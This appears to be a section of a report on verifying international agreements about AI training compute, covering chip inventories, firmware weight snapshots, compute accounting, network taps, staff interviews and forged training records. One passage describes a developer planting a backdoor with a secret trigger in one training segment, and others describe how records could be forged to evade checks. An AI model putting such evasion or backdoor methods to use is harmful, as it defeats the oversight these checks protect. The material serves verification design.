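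Most importantly, the chip inventory has to be trustworthy. If the developer did the extra work on 2,500 chips that are not in the inventory, no draw can select them, and sampling chips will miss that work just as sampling from an incomplete list of records would.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that inspectors could start counting chips and checking serial numbers within a year if states let them into data centres. Inspectors would look for undeclared chips by tracing the supply chain instead of searching for secret buildings. Fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make suitable chips in 2023, so an international body could in principle register each chip when it left the factory and record every later sale.

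### Inspecting a sample of chips

An inspector who finds a chip still needs some trace of what it did. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes that the chip's firmware save hashed weight snapshots at random times, because a developer that knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each one. The inspector would confirm the chip's serial number, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering. The developer would then have to produce training records that lead to the weights behind each hash, and a hash with no matching record would reveal omitted work.

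How many chips must the verifier inspect? Let C be the number of chips the developer owns, a the operations one chip can do in a day, H the size of run that matters, and T the length of the run in days. The verifier inspects s chips every M days, each chip takes r snapshots a day on average, and β is again the highest acceptable chance of a miss. In this notation, Shavit's formula is:

```
q = H / (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−r × M))
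s = ln β / ln(1 − q) × M / T
```

The run needs at least H/(aT) chips to finish in time, and dividing that number by C gives their minimum share of the developer's stock. The second factor in q is the chance that a chip in the run took at least one snapshot during a monitoring period. Multiplying the two factors gives q, the chance that one inspected chip is incriminating. It plays the same role as the faulty share in the sample-size formula for records. The verifier can spread the inspections over the whole run, so each round needs only M/T of them.

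Shavit calculated the number of inspections for several sizes of run. These two rows are for a developer with 100,000 chips and a 90% chance of detection:

| Size of run (H) | Chips needed to finish in a year | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| About 10^25 operations | 314 | 771 |
| 1.27×10^26 operations | 4,030 | 60 |

The figures assume a year-long run, inspections every 30 days and an average of one snapshot per chip every ten days. They also assume that the developer runs each chip at a full 10^15 operations per second, the 2023 figure for Nvidia's H100. If chips are three times as fast, the same run needs a third as many chips, and the verifier needs about three times as many inspections.

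The guarantee covers only runs of at least 2H operations. A snapshot from the first H operations does not prove a violation, since the developer could have stopped there, so the calculation counts only snapshots from the second H operations. For a 90% chance of catching a run of 10^26 operations, the verifier has to set H to half that number. The formula then gives about 152 inspections a year, compared with about 76 if H were 10^26.

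Training on fewer chips for longer barely helps a developer avoid detection. If a developer halves the number of chips, each round of inspections is half as likely to find one, but the run lasts through twice as many rounds. Shavit found that this lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely. A better way to cheat is for several companies to contribute a few chips each, and to counter this, the verifier would have to treat the companies as one owner. For ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimated that catching a run of 10^25 operations would take 232,000 inspections a year. About 232 inspectors could do this if each checked 1,000 chips a year, fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

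This system exists only as a design. Many of the chips sold by 2023 lacked the necessary security features, and Shavit had no reliable way for firmware to tell training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Baker and colleagues judged in 2025 that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips were unlikely to be robust, which is partly why inspectors look for physical tampering.

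### Accounting for all the chip time

Compute accounting is meant to explain nearly all of the developer's chip time, not just a sample. As Scher and Thiergart describe it, a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, lets a verifier confirm the entries, and then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

A developer with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, has 36.5 million chip-days in a year. At 90% of capacity, a secret run of 10^26 operations would use 1.3 million of these, so the developer can rule one out by accounting for more than 96.5% of its chip time. An extra 10^25 operations on top of a declared run would use only 0.35% of the chip time, so ruling them out requires accounting for more than 99.65%.

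Baker and colleagues describe three ways to compare declared work with measurements from outside the chips:

| Method | What the verifier measures | What it compares | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed efficiency | Hours that the chips were active | The hours that an efficient developer would need for the declared work | Nobody knows the best achievable efficiency exactly |
| Power use | Electricity that the chips drew | The operations that this much power allows, and the declared operations | Power per operation varies with the type of work and the temperature |
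| Physical signature | Patterns in power or data traffic over time | The pattern that the declared work should produce | A developer might produce the same pattern in fewer hours |

The first method shows how precise these measurements have to be. Suppose the developer in the running example did its extra 10^25 operations within the declared 62.5 million chip-hours by running the chips at 44% of capacity instead of the stated 40%. A verifier that expects 40% will find every hour accounted for. One that expects 44% will find 10% of the hours unexplained, but it would find the same for an honest developer that ran at 40%. Baker and colleagues suggest helping honest developers reach the assumed efficiency.

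Power readings are also hard to interpret, partly because chips often repeat some operations during training instead of storing the results, so they do more operations than the model strictly requires. Meta also noticed that its training speed for the model Llama 3 varied by 1% to 2% between day and night. Baker and colleagues conclude that outside measurements best suit agreements in which a small amount of undeclared computing does little harm.

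With an independent count of chip time, a developer that wants to hide work without leaving a gap has to pad its other records until they add up to the measured total. Padding is overstatement, which a random draw of records can find. The developer might declare the same job several times, or submit code containing long calculations that it never ran. The verifier can look for duplicates fairly easily, but Baker and colleagues expect the unused calculations to be the hardest form of padding to detect.

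Scher and Thiergart also propose reducing the amount of chip time that needs explaining by dividing some chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The groups could still answer users' questions in text, but they would exchange updates too slowly to work together on one large training run. Inspectors could confirm this by checking the network equipment, without seeing any code.

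Electricity meters and cameras already exist, but the models needed to turn power readings into reliable operation counts do not. Most of the methods in Scher and Thiergart's report need years of research and development before anyone can use them.

### Committing to the network traffic

Another approach takes the job of recording away from the developer. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes putting devices called network taps on the cables of a data centre. The system would work in five steps:

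1. The taps hash all the traffic that passes and send only the hashes to the verifier.
2. The developer keeps the traffic itself, or enough information to reproduce it, and writes a list saying what each stretch contains.
3. The verifier later picks random hashes.
4. The developer supplies the matching traffic to an isolated set of computers inside its own facility, where at least three machines repeat the work. The developer trusts one of them, the verifier another and a third party the last.
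5. If all three agree, they release a short verdict.

The steps come in the same order as in commit-then-challenge, but the developer no longer decides what goes into the commitment. If the developer leaves a job off its list, the verifier can still draw the hashes of that job's traffic. If the developer can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the check.

A tap records only what crosses its cable, which makes training harder to monitor than everyday use of a finished model. For everyday use, Cankaya would enclose a few hundred chips at a time and record what goes in and out. In training, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates, so the monitored boundary might have to surround the whole cluster. A developer that kept its data and checkpoints inside could then do a lot of work without sending much across the boundary. The alternative is to tap the much faster connections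 between the chips. At 100 gigabytes per second, a single tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so Baker and colleagues expect such taps to store only random samples or to process the data immediately.

The developer might also smuggle data past the taps, for instance by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya aims to keep such leaks below a few thousand bits per second, which is too slow for most large jobs, rather than to stop every one.

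Nobody has built the complete system, but some of its parts exist. The Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 devices to copy and time-stamp its traffic, and researchers have built a switch that removes hidden signals from network data. Cankaya has written software that exactly reproduces the rounding of one small language model, Qwen3-4B. Engineers have not yet shown that they can reliably split the fastest optical signals, and nobody has yet built a signal-removing device that two rival states could trust. Cankaya leaves the details of resource accounting to other researchers' unpublished work.

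### Asking the staff

Verifiers could look for omitted work much sooner by talking to employees, because an engineer who worked on a run will notice that it is missing from the list. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, excluding data-centre staff and suppliers.

One proposal is that the developer regularly send all relevant employees to an office that the verifier controls. There they could read the developer's declarations in private and say whether anything is false or missing. Because all relevant employees go, a visit does not identify anyone as a whistleblower. The method needs no new technology, but no one can calculate its chance of success. A developer might give the secret work to a small, loyal team, which could shrink further as AI takes over more of the engineering.

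These methods matter even to a verifier that samples records well. In Baker and colleagues' analysis, a set of checks is about as strong as its weakest part, because a cheating developer will choose the violation that is hardest to catch. If a verifier would catch false records 95% of the time and omitted ones 10% of the time, such a developer will omit records.

### A single record that matters

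Some violations are too small for either kind of sampling to catch reliably. Suppose the developer plants a backdoor, a hidden response to a secret trigger, in one segment out of 10,000. A sample of 59 records has a 0.59% chance of including that segment.

Penalties cannot make up for such a low chance of detection. If the backdoor is worth $100 million to the developer and honest developers fail the whole check 0.5% of the time, the formula gives a deposit of about $110 billion.

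The verifier can improve on sampling if it has a test that takes little enough computation to run on every record. Reading training data takes far less computation than training on them. A language model one-hundredth the size of the developer's could read all the text for about 0.3% of the computation of the original run. Baker and colleagues suggest using such a model to look for malicious or forbidden material, and running it inside a secure facility so that the data do not leak. They also propose having the developer show where a random sample of the data came from.

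This test finds forbidden data that the developer recorded honestly. To get past it, the developer must falsify the data list for that segment. A replay would expose the false record, but the verifier must still happen to replay that one record out of 10,000.

### Records joined from two runs

A developer can hide half of a training run with a single false record. Suppose it trains model B on forbidden data for the first 5,000 segments and on permitted data for the rest. It also trains model A for 5,000 segments, using only permitted data. It then commits to A's history, followed by one false record and the second half of B's history.

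The false record starts with A's weights and ends with B's, so each record begins where the previous one ended, and the history ends at the real finished model. Every replay succeeds except that of the false record, which a draw of 59 records would probably miss. Baker and colleagues call this a "glue-ing" attack and recommend running tests that take little compute on every segment instead of relying on a random draw.

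One such test measures how far the weights moved during each segment. Two separately trained models are usually much further apart than 15 minutes of training could explain, so the join stands out. The developer could spread the jump over 500 records to make each step look normal, but then 500 records would be faulty, and 59 random replays would find at least one of them with 95% probability. The developer also has to train both models, and compute accounting might reveal the extra chip time.

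Researchers have tested these defences in only a few experiments. Baker and colleagues list more than a dozen possible tests but do not know which combination would rule out every forgery.

### False histories that replay correctly

A replay confirms that a record describes a computation that leads from one set of weights to another, but the record can still be misleading about the run. A developer could split a run of 1.2×10^26 operations into two registered runs of 6×10^25 each, with the second starting where the first stopped. Both runs' records would be true and complete, but each run would be below the threshold.

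Shavit's remedy is to require every run to start from random weights that a known program generates from a short seed. The verifier can run the same program and compare the weights. If the developer started from an existing model instead, the verifier should add that model's training operations to the total.

The training code can also be deceptive. Baker and colleagues describe code that claims to learn from the data but really copies in finished weights that the developer has hidden there. A replay with the same code copies the same weights and matches perfectly. The verifier can prevent this by insisting that the code have the normal structure of training:

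```
g(i)    =  gradient of the loss for batch i at weights W(i)
W(i+1)  =  W(i) + u(g(1), ..., g(i))
```

The loss measures the model's error, and u is the rule that turns gradients into an update. The verifier computes the gradients with its own software and accepts only a short, simple program for u, for example one of fewer than 10,000 characters. The developer then cannot hide a set of finished weights in u. It might still manipulate the code that calculates the loss, so the verifier has to examine that code more closely.

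Shavit suggests that the developer commit to its data and settings before training starts, when it does not yet know which weights the run will produce. This makes it much harder to invent a training history that ends at a particular set of weights. Like Proof-of-Training-Data, the method does not extend easily to reinforcement learning.

The developer must also finalize its records without knowing every test that the verifier will use, which makes it harder to forge records that pass. The IAEA keeps some of its methods secret for the same reason. If the developer has to keep its records for years, the verifier can recheck them with better tests, so forged records may also have to pass tests that don't exist yet.

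### What error-correcting codes can and cannot expose

Ateniese and colleagues protect stored files with error-correcting codes, which make a tiny loss easy to detect. For example, if a file consists of the numbers 3 and 5, a code can treat them as the heights of a straight line at positions 1 and 2, then add the heights at positions 3 and 4, which are 7 and 9. Any two of the four numbers are enough to recover the line and therefore the file. To make the 5 unrecoverable, someone has to withhold three of the four, so a request for one number at random will fail 75% of the time.

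Longer files use curves instead of lines, but the principle is the same. Some blockchains use it for data availability sampling, which lets an ordinary computer check that a large block of data is public without downloading all of it.

A developer could encode its 10,000 records as 20,000 pieces, any 10,000 of which would be enough to rebuild the rest. To make even one record unrecoverable, it would have to withhold at least 10,001 pieces, and five random requests would have a 97% chance of hitting at least one missing piece. Losing a single checkpoint would no longer matter, because the developer could rebuild it. The encoding would double the storage needed, to about 40 petabytes in the example before counting optimizer state.

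The code does not protect against false data. If the true numbers are 3 and 5 but the developer writes 3 and 4, the encoded numbers are 3, 4, 5 and 6. They form a straight line, none is missing, and every request succeeds. A missing piece is detectable because the other pieces determine what it should be, but they contain no information about what the chips did. The code also cannot reveal the 1,112 omitted segments, because the developer never included them in the file it encoded.
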